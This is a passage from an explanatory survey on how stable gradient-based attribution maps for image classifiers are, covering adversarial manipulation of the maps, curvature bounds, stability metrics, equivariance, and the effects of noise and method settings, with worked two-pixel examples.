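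Muzellec and colleagues tested the influence of the fine detail more directly. The gradient predicts the model's output after a small step $\varepsilon$ as $f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$. They removed the high spatial frequencies from the gradient and checked how much worse the prediction became. Even after heavy filtering, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient, while a shuffled gradient, random noise and a zero gradient all did clearly worse. However, the result depends on the steps, because a step with little fine detail can't show whether the fine part of the gradient matters.

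Muzellec and colleagues then made attribution maps from filtered gradients of a ResNet50 and scored them by restoring and deleting pixels in order of importance. Filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37. They had chosen the filter strength to maximise this score on different images. A second measure, the correlation between the scores of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed, hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient. They discount this measure because even random maps do better on it when they contain more fine detail. The improvement from filtering was smaller for vision transformers, where they suspect the noise has a different cause.

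## How far can a map change while the predicted class stays the same?

Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives of one pixel varied widely along a line of images that all looked alike. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou asked a broader question in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which they posted in 2017 and published in 2019. They wanted to know how different the whole map can become if somebody picks the most damaging change to the image, provided that no pixel value moves by more than a small budget $\epsilon$ and that the predicted class stays the same:

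$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(M(x),\, M(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $M$ is the attribution map, and $D$ is any measure of how much two maps differ. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value change by up to about 3% of the range, which a person usually can't see.

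Nobody can check every permitted image, so researchers use optimisation to search for one that changes the map as much as possible. The change they find is a lower bound on the largest possible change, because another image may change the map more. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations*, derive an upper bound.

### Random and optimised changes

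Ghorbani and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes credit for the difference back to the pixels. They rescaled the scores in each map to add up to 1, so only the relative scores count. For ImageNet they used SqueezeNet, a compact network from 2016, and 512 photographs that it classified correctly. For CIFAR-10 they trained their own small convolutional network, which reached 73% accuracy.

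The baseline was random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. For all three methods on ImageNet with $\epsilon = 8$, the maps before and after shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. Two unrelated maps would share about 2%, so the overlap was still well above chance. The overall shape of the maps changed much less than the overlap suggests.

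One version of the optimised changes was designed to reduce the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Another was designed to move the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as possible. Both changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size, as measured by top-1,000 overlap and by rank correlation, and the effect was significant even with a budget of 2, less than 1% of the range. Ghorbani and colleagues plot the average results but don't give the values. A third version shifted the scores towards a chosen part of the image. In their example, the highlights of all three methods moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

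These changes hardly affected the network's confidence, and it rose in the paper's opening examples. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods, and the small CIFAR-10 images were less affected than the ImageNet ones.

### Choosing the new map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tried to replace the map with one of their own choosing. They looked for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that makes the following sum small:

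$$\| M(\tilde{x}) - T \|^2 + \gamma\, \| g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \|^2$$

$T$ is the target map, $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is stricter than requiring the same predicted class, because it penalises a change in any class's score. In one example, the target was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated", and the new map shows those words.

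The main experiment used randomly drawn pairs of ImageNet photographs. The map of one photograph was the target, and the other photograph was altered so that its map would resemble the target. The experiment covered 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16. Four were the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The fifth, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer below in proportion to their contributions. The sixth, pattern attribution, multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns during the backward pass.

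The predicted class never changed, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001. The altered photographs still closely resembled the originals, but their maps now closely resembled the target maps. Results for the plain gradient were similar on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Guided backpropagation and LRP usually produce much cleaner maps than the gradient does, so the cleanness of a map is not evidence that it is stable.

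All four networks date from 2012 to 2016, but a 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still describes such manipulation as well documented.

### A classifier with two pixels

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions, although the output doesn't. A tiny change to an image close to a boundary can therefore produce a very different gradient.

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows, with two pixels, how a map can change while the predicted class stays the same. A ReLU network can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and max-pooling layers compute maxima directly. Suppose that $f$ is the logit of the predicted class and that the only other class has a constant logit of 0.

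| | Image A: (1.00, 0.99) | Image B: (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |

Each pixel has changed by 0.01 and the logits and probabilities are exactly the same, but all the attribution has moved from one pixel to the other.

Integrated Gradients doesn't solve this problem, even though it averages the gradient along a line. The line from the baseline (0, 0) to image A consists of the points $(\alpha, 0.99\alpha)$. The first pixel is larger at every point after the start, so the gradient is (1, 0) all the way and the attributions are $1.00 \times 1$ and $0.99 \times 0$. On the line to image B, the second pixel is larger at every point after the start. The two lines end close together but stay on opposite sides of the boundary, so each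 average includes gradients from only one side. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same situation for a small ReLU network whose output has a ridge.

A different baseline can prevent the flip. The line from the baseline (0, 0.5) to image A starts where the second pixel is larger and crosses the boundary only after 98% of its length. The attributions are then almost the same for the two images, about (0.02, 0.48) for image A and (0, 0.50) for image B. This fits the finding that Integrated Gradients was harder to disturb than the plain gradient but not immune. Wang and colleagues also altered 200 ImageNet photographs to change a ResNet-50's plain gradient maps, without targeting any other method. The Integrated Gradients maps changed as well, and by more than the SmoothGrad maps did.

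The gradient is correct for both images, since a tiny change to the smaller pixel has no effect on the maximum. But neither map shows that the two pixels are nearly interchangeable. Setting the first pixel of image A to zero lowers the logit only from 1.00 to 0.99, although the map gave that pixel all the attribution.

### The Hessian bound

If the network is smooth, for example because it uses SoftPlus instead of ReLU, the gradient changes gradually and second derivatives describe how fast. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all of them:

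$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

Each entry gives the rate at which pixel $i$'s derivative changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, a first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) \approx \nabla S(x) + H\delta$$

$H$ is symmetric, so one can split $\delta$ into perpendicular components, each of which $H$ multiplies by a single number. These numbers are the eigenvalues $\xi_i$. No component grows by a factor of more than the largest $|\xi_i|$, so neither does $\delta$ as a whole:

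$$\big\| \nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \big\|_2 \approx \| H\delta \|_2 \le \max_i |\xi_i| \cdot \|\delta\|_2$$

Wang and colleagues state this bound as a theorem. The change reaches the bound when $\delta$ points along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. The approximation is only good for small steps, but it becomes a strict bound if $\max_i |\xi_i|$ is the largest value anywhere on the line between the two images.

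The two-pixel classifier has a smooth version. Replacing the ReLU in it with SoftPlus gives

$$f_\beta(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\right)$$

Its gradient is $(p,\ 1-p)$ with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is $2\beta p(1-p)$, which is at most $\beta/2$. Images A and B are about 0.0141 apart. With $\beta = 10$, the bound on the gradient's change is 0.071. The gradient actually changes from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525), a distance of 0.071, so the bound is almost exact. With $\beta = 1000$, the gradient flips almost completely, a change of 1.41, and the bound of 7.07 is too loose to be useful.

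As $\beta$ grows further, the function approaches the true maximum and the bound goes to infinity. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each region, so the formula applied to a single image would imply that the gradient map never changes, but this is true only until the changing image reaches the first region boundary.

### Surfaces of constant output

The bound above ignores the requirement that the output stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues include it by considering the surface of all images that give the predicted class the same score. With two pixels, this surface is a contour line. The gradient is always perpendicular to it, so if two nearby images on the same surface have gradients in very different directions, the surface probably bends sharply between them. For a SoftPlus network and gradients rescaled to length 1, written $n$, they prove that

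$$\| n(x) - n(\tilde{x}) \| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \beta\, C\; d(x, \tilde{x})$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the images, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

A map can therefore change a lot if the surface bends sharply, or if it is so folded that the route along it is much longer than the straight line. For example, the contour of the two-pixel maximum at the value 1 consists of two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The route from A to B along this contour is 0.02 long, while the straight-line distance is 0.0141. All the bending happens at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

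The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the evidence that trained networks have strongly curved surfaces has to come from the experiments. If the gradients at two images are perpendicular, rescaling them to length 1 leaves them $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a path of length 0.1 between the images requires a curvature of at least 14 somewhere nearby. The proof covers only the plain gradient, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for methods such as LRP, because their manipulations worked on those too.

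### The number of pixels

If each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the whole image can move by a step of length up to $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{N}$ is about 388. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 55. The same invisible change per pixel therefore allows a step about seven times as long in the larger image.

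Ghorbani and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why ImageNet maps were more fragile. They consider a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ a nonlinear function. For a small change $\delta$, each pixel's derivative changes, relative to its old value, by

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, even if the Euclidean norm of $w$ stays fixed.

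However, every pixel's score in this example grows or shrinks by the same factor, so a map rescaled to add up to 1 doesn't change. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two units with different weights, because the image then determines how much each unit contributes to the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse such a network in an appendix and show that the direction that changes the map most is generally different from the one that changes the class score most. On CIFAR-10 images they found that the two directions can be perpendicular, which helps to explain how a map can change so much while the label stays the same.

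The Hessian also gives a rough comparison between noise and the worst case. If every pixel value moves by $\pm\epsilon$ at random, the typical change in the gradient is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \xi_i^2} \qquad \text{compared with a limit of} \qquad \epsilon \sqrt{N}\, \max_i |\xi_i|$$

If all the curvature lies in a single direction, random noise in a 224 by 224 colour image changes the map by about 1/388 of the worst-case amount. Noise causes the full worst-case change if the curvature is equally strong in every direction. A worst-case result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of everyday noise unless we also know how the curvature is spread across directions.

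### Does the worst case matter in practice?

Many people who use attribution maps have no adversary. A hospital's camera adds noise, but nobody chooses that noise to do the most damage, so it might be reasonable to ignore optimised changes there.

One reply is that some users do have adversaries. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that somebody could draw attention away from the relevant part of a medical image, and that this might be especially hard to notice because the diagnosis stays the same. Another is that we can learn about the maps from manipulated images even if such images are unlikely. If two photographs look identical and get nearly identical scores for every class, but have unrelated maps, a plausible map can't be taken as evidence that the network used what the map highlights.

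Random noise also changed the maps, leaving less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place. But this figure depends on a strict measure, top-k overlap, which counts a highlight as lost if it moves by one pixel. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this strictness makes random noise look like a strong attack. They count a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. For a normally trained ResNet-50 under random noise, allowing a distance of three pixels raised the overlap from 0.38 to 0.79 for plain gradient maps and from 0.26 to 0.71 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients was the less stable of the two here, contrary to the earlier result on SqueezeNet.

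These higher figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because allowing a distance of three pixels lets unrelated maps match by chance. Three pixels in every direction gives a 7 by 7 window. If a map has 1,000 top pixels scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their windows cover about 62% of it, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.62. The chance level is lower if the top pixels are clustered, as they often are, but 0.79 is still not close to perfect stability.

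Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a change to the image, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with the lenient measure. They counted an answer as agreeing with the strict measure only if the person preferred the original map. Someone who thought the two maps differed but both suited the photograph was counted as agreeing with the lenient measure, so the survey is weak evidence that people see the maps as alike.

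### Is the network or the method fragile?

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the fragility found in these tests comes from the network, not the attribution method. The network may process two images differently even if they look the same to a person, and in that case their maps should differ. In one of their examples, adding uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to copies of an image changed the predicted class for about half of them. They propose comparing maps only between images that are close together and have similar logits for the predicted class. To produce such neighbours, they trained a generative network for each test image.

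One study compared well-trained and badly trained classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. An existing stability score ranked Integrated Gradients last among the attribution methods for the good CIFAR-10 classifier and fourth for the bad one. The study's own measure ranked the methods in the same order for both, which the researchers take as a sign that it isolates the effect of the attribution method from that of the classifier.

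The two-pixel classifier is a problem for this proposal. Images A and B have the same logit and lie very close together, so they count as similar, but the gradient flips between them because the function has a corner there. The gradient describes that corner correctly, so similar logits don't guarantee that the network treats two images alike. The condition was also loose in practice. In the images that Kiourti and colleagues display, the logit may differ from the original by up to 5, which changes the odds against a rival class by a factor of about 150 if the rival's logit stays the same.

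Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the changes in the map to the network rather than the attribution method. Anyone who relies on the map has the same problem either way, but the remedy may depend on the cause. A better attribution method can't remove a sharp bend in the network's function, although it can average over one.

### A vision transformer

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. For each photograph, they took another image from the class that the network ranked second and faintly blended in the pixels that mattered most to the network's prediction for that other image. This method takes a single step and uses only the network's outputs and maps, so the worst-case change in the maps is probably much larger.

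The change in a map is the total absolute difference between the old and new maps, as a percentage of the old map's total. The table shows this change for plain gradient maps when the trace used the top 20% of pixel values. The numbers in brackets are the average change in confidence, in percentage points.

| Change to the image | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace at 3% strength | 56.4% (1.5) | 57.7% (0.9) |
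| Matching Gaussian noise | 45.7% (0.6) | 30.3% (0.3) |
| Trace at 15% strength | 81.7% (9.6) | 119.4% (6.5) |
| Matching Gaussian noise | 73.9% (3.8) | 75.0% (1.7) |

A network can have more stable predictions than another but less stable maps. With faint noise, the transformer's maps were more stable than the ResNet's. With the trace, they no longer were, and at the higher strength they changed much more than the ResNet's, even though the transformer's confidence changed less.

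Part of the measured percentage change may be a change of scale, because doubling every score in a map counts as a 100% change even though the order of the pixels stays the same. The blended images also differed more from the originals in SSIM than the noisy images did, which gave the trace an advantage over the noise in changing the maps. The trace also contains real features of the second-ranked class, and if the network responds to them, a faithful map should change to some extent.

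## How is stability measured, and do ordinary image changes disturb the maps?

Pesce and colleagues measured how much each map changed but did not relate this to how much the image changed. A map that changes by half after a barely visible alteration is less stable than one that changes by half after a large alteration. Several stability measures therefore divide the change in the map by the change in another quantity, and their results can differ greatly depending on which quantity is used.

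### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by the distance between the two images:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\| M(x) - M(x') \|_2}{\| x - x' \|_2}$$

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The local estimate is the largest ratio of output change to input change between $x$ and any image close to it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ignore distant images because unrelated photographs need not have similar maps.

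For the two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient map flips between images A and B, which gives

$$\frac{\|(1, 0) - (0, 1)\|_2}{\|(1.00, 0.99) - (0.99, 1.00)\|_2} = \frac{1.414}{0.01414} = 100$$

A has worse neighbours than B. The gradient flips just past (0.995, 0.995), which is half as far from A as B is, so the estimate for A is close to 200. For an image whose two pixels differ by only 0.001, the estimate is about 2,000, and it grows without limit as the difference shrinks.

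SmoothGrad prevents this by averaging over noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad has a finite Lipschitz constant. The constant grows with the model's largest gradient, shrinks as the noise level $\sigma$ rises, and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. In the two-pixel example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the maps of A and B become about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio falls from 100 to 5.6.

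Finding the maximum is hard for a real network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial image based on the results of earlier ones. They allowed 200 trials per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, two slower methods that hide parts of the input. They computed the estimate for 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, and small changes affected every method, LIME most of all. The computation required limited them to a few ImageNet photographs. For one of these, a ResNet gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the two gradient maps looked very different.

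Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods and don't say what value counts as good. These comparisons can mislead, because doubling every score in a map doubles the estimate without changing which pixels the map highlights.

### Maximum and average sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, don't divide at all. Their maximum sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as standard, is the largest change in the map within a radius $r$:

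$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \| M(x') - M(x) \|$$

They chose to measure the change itself because the Lipschitz ratio of a ReLU network's gradient can be infinite, while the change is finite as long as the scores are. In the two-pixel example, the change is 1.41 for any radius large enough to include an image on the other side of the boundary. However, two results are comparable only if they use the same radius.

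Yeh and colleagues rescaled each map to length 1, so a change of 0 means identical maps, 1.41 means unrelated ones and 2 means every score has changed sign. They then took the largest change in the map across 50 randomly altered copies of each image, in which no pixel value moved by more than 0.1. Fifty random samples are very unlikely to include anything near the worst case in an image with thousands of pixels, so these figures are better evidence about ordinary noise than about optimised changes. The table gives averages over 50 images per dataset, with the SmoothGrad version of each method in brackets.

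| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 (0.28) | 1.15 (1.15) | 1.16 (0.59) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 (0.26) | 1.08 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.48) |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 0.58 (0.29) | 1.18 (1.15) | 1.09 (0.41) |

A change of 1.16 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.33, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. SmoothGrad roughly halved the changes on MNIST and ImageNet but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

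This definition doesn't require the neighbours to have the same predicted class, so a map that rightly changes with the class can get a bad score. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, admit only neighbours with the same output. They also define an average sensitivity, which weights each neighbour $z$ by its probability:

$$\mu_A(x) = \int_{\mathcal{N}_r} D\big(M(x), M(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

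Here $\mathcal{N}_r$ is the set of admitted neighbours and $D$ is any distance between maps. If 49 of 50 neighbours change the map by 0.1 and the last changes it by 1.4, the average is 0.13 and the maximum is 1.4. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes both measures because the average can be acceptable even when one deviation is large.

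### Dividing by changes inside the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a measure based only on the input assumes that the model treats similar inputs alike. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane and then moved some of the points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but some of the moved points had internal representations far from those of the original points and close to those of the other class. The Lipschitz ratio would then count a change in the model's reasoning as instability in the attribution method. Kiourti and colleagues later raised the same objection.

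They propose three measures, all with the same numerator:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)} \right\|_p}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon_{\min})}$$

The maximum covers only neighbours with the same predicted class. The inner division takes place feature by feature, so it gives a relative change, which allows comparisons between methods whose scores have different scales. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The measures differ in $\Delta$:

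| Measure | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\left\| \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p$, the relative change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | $\left\| \frac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)} \right\|_p$, the relative change in a hidden layer $h$ |
| Relative output stability | $\| S(x) - S(x') \|_p$, the change in the logits |

Higher values mean less stable maps, despite the names. Suppose a map changes by 50% after a 1% change in the image. Relative input stability is then 50, whatever happens inside the network. Relative representation stability is only 1.25 if the hidden layer changed by 40%, because the network processed the two images differently. It is also 50 if the hidden layer changed by 1%, and the attribution method is then a more plausible cause of the instability.

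The formula does not handle scores of zero. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel's gradient goes from 0 to 1, an infinite relative change, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ protects only the denominator. Gradient times input gives zero to every pixel whose value is zero, so the measures need adjusting before they can be used on such maps. The result in this example also depends heavily on the choice of $\Delta$. The hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ falls from 0.01 to 0, a relative change of 100%, so relative representation stability would partly discount the flip. Relative output stability would not discount it at all, because the logits are identical.

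Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on three tabular datasets: 1,000 bank clients, 18,876 criminal defendants and 48,842 people from a census. The models were logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. For each dataset, they took 100 test cases and made 50 noisy copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. Every method had its lowest median instability on the input measure, but this comparison isn't very informative because the three measures divide by different quantities. The experiments included no images, so they don't show which method is most stable for pixels.

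Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether a map should be stable when the model isn't. They imagine a classifier that relies on the object and also on background noise that matters in some images but not in others. Someone debugging the classifier would want the map to include the noise. But they argue that the map should ignore the noise if the reader also wants to understand the subject of the pictures, and that it may then need to be more stable than the model. Such a map would omit something the output depends on, so it would be less faithful in the sense used here.

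### Adding a constant to the pixels

Software can store the same picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* to change the input without changing any unit's activation. They added a constant $m$ to every input and subtracted $w \cdot m$ from the bias of each unit in the first layer, so the two changes cancel.

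A linear model with weights (2, 1) shows the effect on the maps. Its input is (0.5, 1) and the shift is (−1, −1), so the bias has to rise from 0 to 3 to keep the output the same.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Output | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
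| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Gradient times input originally gives the two pixels equal credit. After the shift, it treats the first pixel as evidence against the class and gives the second no credit. The gradient stays the same because the weights are unchanged.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-layer network trained to 98.3% accuracy on MNIST. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two encodings, but gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps with a black baseline, because black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset and so shifted with the input. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

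A black baseline is not enough if the shift differs between pixels. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for both baselines. They also worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat. To make gradient times input equal a chosen map $\hat{s}$, one can solve for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla S(x)} - x$$

They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the maps of the digit then showed a cat.

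It is debatable whether these methods give a wrong answer. MNIST digits are white on black, so zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, and turning a pixel white should have a different effect from turning it black. Both maps can be correct because they describe different changes to the pixel, but a user who doesn't know the encoding won't know which change a map describes. For Integrated Gradients, a simple remedy is to define the baseline as a picture and shift it in the same way as the image. The difference $x - x'$ and all the gradients along the line then stay the same, even for the checkerboard and the cat.

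### Flips, shifts and rotations

If somebody moves a photograph of a cat ten pixels to the right, the map should move too. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure this with an equivariance score:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(M, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \cos\big( M(gx),\ gM(x) \big)$$

$G$ is a set of transformations, such as all shifts up to a certain size. For each transformation $g$ in $G$, the score uses cosine similarity to compare the map of the transformed image with the original image's map after $g$ is applied to it. The invariance score uses the untransformed map $M(x)$ instead, so it suits explanations that don't refer to positions, such as a list of influential training images.

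For example, suppose an image is a single row of four pixels with the map (0, 3, 1, 0), and shifting it one pixel to the right changes the map to (0, 0, 3, 1). The equivariance score is 1, but the invariance score is only 0.3. Any similarity measure that compares the maps pixel by pixel would also wrongly indicate instability.

Gradient maps are perfectly equivariant if the model's output is exactly unaffected by the transformation. Let $P$ be a matrix that rearranges the pixels, with $S(Px) = S(x)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides gives $P^\top \nabla S(Px) = \nabla S(x)$. The transpose of such a matrix is its inverse, so

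$$\nabla S(Px) = P\, \nabla S(x)$$

In the two-pixel example, image B is image A with its pixels swapped. Swapping the pixels doesn't change their maximum, so the gradient map has to swap too. Its equivariance score for the swap is therefore a perfect 1, although its Lipschitz ratio is 100. The two measures disagree because the Lipschitz ratio compares attributions at the same position, whereas the equivariance score compares each pixel's attribution before and after the pixel moves.

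Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the same for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, provided the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. A uniformly black baseline meets this condition, but a random one doesn't. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, with a network built to ignore shifts. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, produced clearly different maps for two shifted copies of a T-shirt, although both copies had exactly the same class probability.

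The guarantee quickly fails for models that are only nearly invariant. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs, Crabbé and van der Schaar used networks designed to give similar outputs when an image is reflected or rotated in steps of 45 degrees. These networks' attribution maps were much less equivariant than those of the exactly invariant networks. As training went on, the outputs stayed almost invariant while the gradients lost their equivariance. Some of the loss may come from the rotations, since rotating an image by 45 degrees blends neighbouring pixels. But equivariance also fell significantly in a Fashion-MNIST network that had learned to ignore shifts by training on randomly shifted images.

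A tiny asymmetry in a model's output can produce a large one in its gradient. The function $x_1 + x_2$ doesn't change when the two pixels are swapped. If we add $0.01 \sin(500 x_1)$, a swap changes the output by at most 0.02, but the derivative with respect to the first pixel ranges from −4 to 6, while the derivative with respect to the second is always 1. The gradient maps of such a model are correct but not equivariant. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the attribution method is at fault unless the model is exactly invariant.

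### Noise and compression

Researchers have tested Gaussian noise more than any other ordinary image change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added it to an MNIST digit three times. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the maps varied considerably, with LIME and occlusion varying the most. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the class score.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran a larger test on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They compared gradient maps before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, using ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and versions trained on images altered to fool them. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for the specially trained networks. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, meaning the noise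 left almost nothing of the original pixel order. Rank correlation is a harsh measure here because it counts every background pixel, especially as the maps kept the sign of each score. The top-pixel overlap that Kamath and colleagues measured suggests that the strongest scores are more stable than the overall order, although the two tests used different noise.

The type of noise also matters. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tests salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels black or white. This noise reduced the classifier's accuracy so much that the lowest noise level altered only three pixels. Training methods that made maps more stable under Gaussian noise also helped with salt-and-pepper noise, but some of them helped less.

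None of these experiments used image compression, and their results don't easily transfer to it. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely, so the errors in neighbouring pixels are related, unlike independent noise. Two changes of equal size can have very different effects on the gradient, depending on their direction. If the gradient is especially sensitive to fine patterns, compression might disturb the map more than noise of the same size, but only a direct test could settle this.

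### The method's own settings

A map can change with the attribution method's settings, even when the image and the model stay the same. Bansal and colleagues varied the settings of several methods on the same 1,735 photographs. Occlusion maps depend on patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the class score. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

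LIME greys out random combinations of small regions, and its maps often changed when Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed. Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, stops the network from recognizing the class. For ordinary networks, its maps varied greatly with the number of search steps. SmoothGrad's maps were also sensitive to the number of noisy copies and the noise level.

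These differences are easy to miss in published averages. Changing LIME's random seed altered individual maps but hardly affected the average accuracy over the dataset, so a stable average offers little reassurance to someone relying on the map of a single medical scan. Changing the number of regions had a far larger effect on the average, which by one measure of accuracy varied about 130 times as much as it did between seeds.

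Smoothing can also make the maps of two different models look alike. The SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet became more similar to the plain gradient maps of the specially trained ResNet as the number of copies grew, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. The average similarity was 0.38 with guided backpropagation and 0.24 with plain gradients. Bansal and colleagues warn that a user could conclude from such maps that the two networks work the same way.

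Some settings, such as the patch size, change what the map measures, so a different map may be correct. Differences between random seeds are only sampling error. This error can make a method look less stable than it is. If SmoothGrad draws fresh noise for the original image and the altered one, the two maps will differ even if the alteration had no effect. Averaging 800 noisy copies instead of 50 cuts the sampling error to a quarter, and using the same noise samples for both images removes most of the problem without extra computation. The plain gradient has no settings and always gives the same map for the same image, but it is also one of the methods that noise in the image disturbs most.

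## Do the maps change when the class changes?

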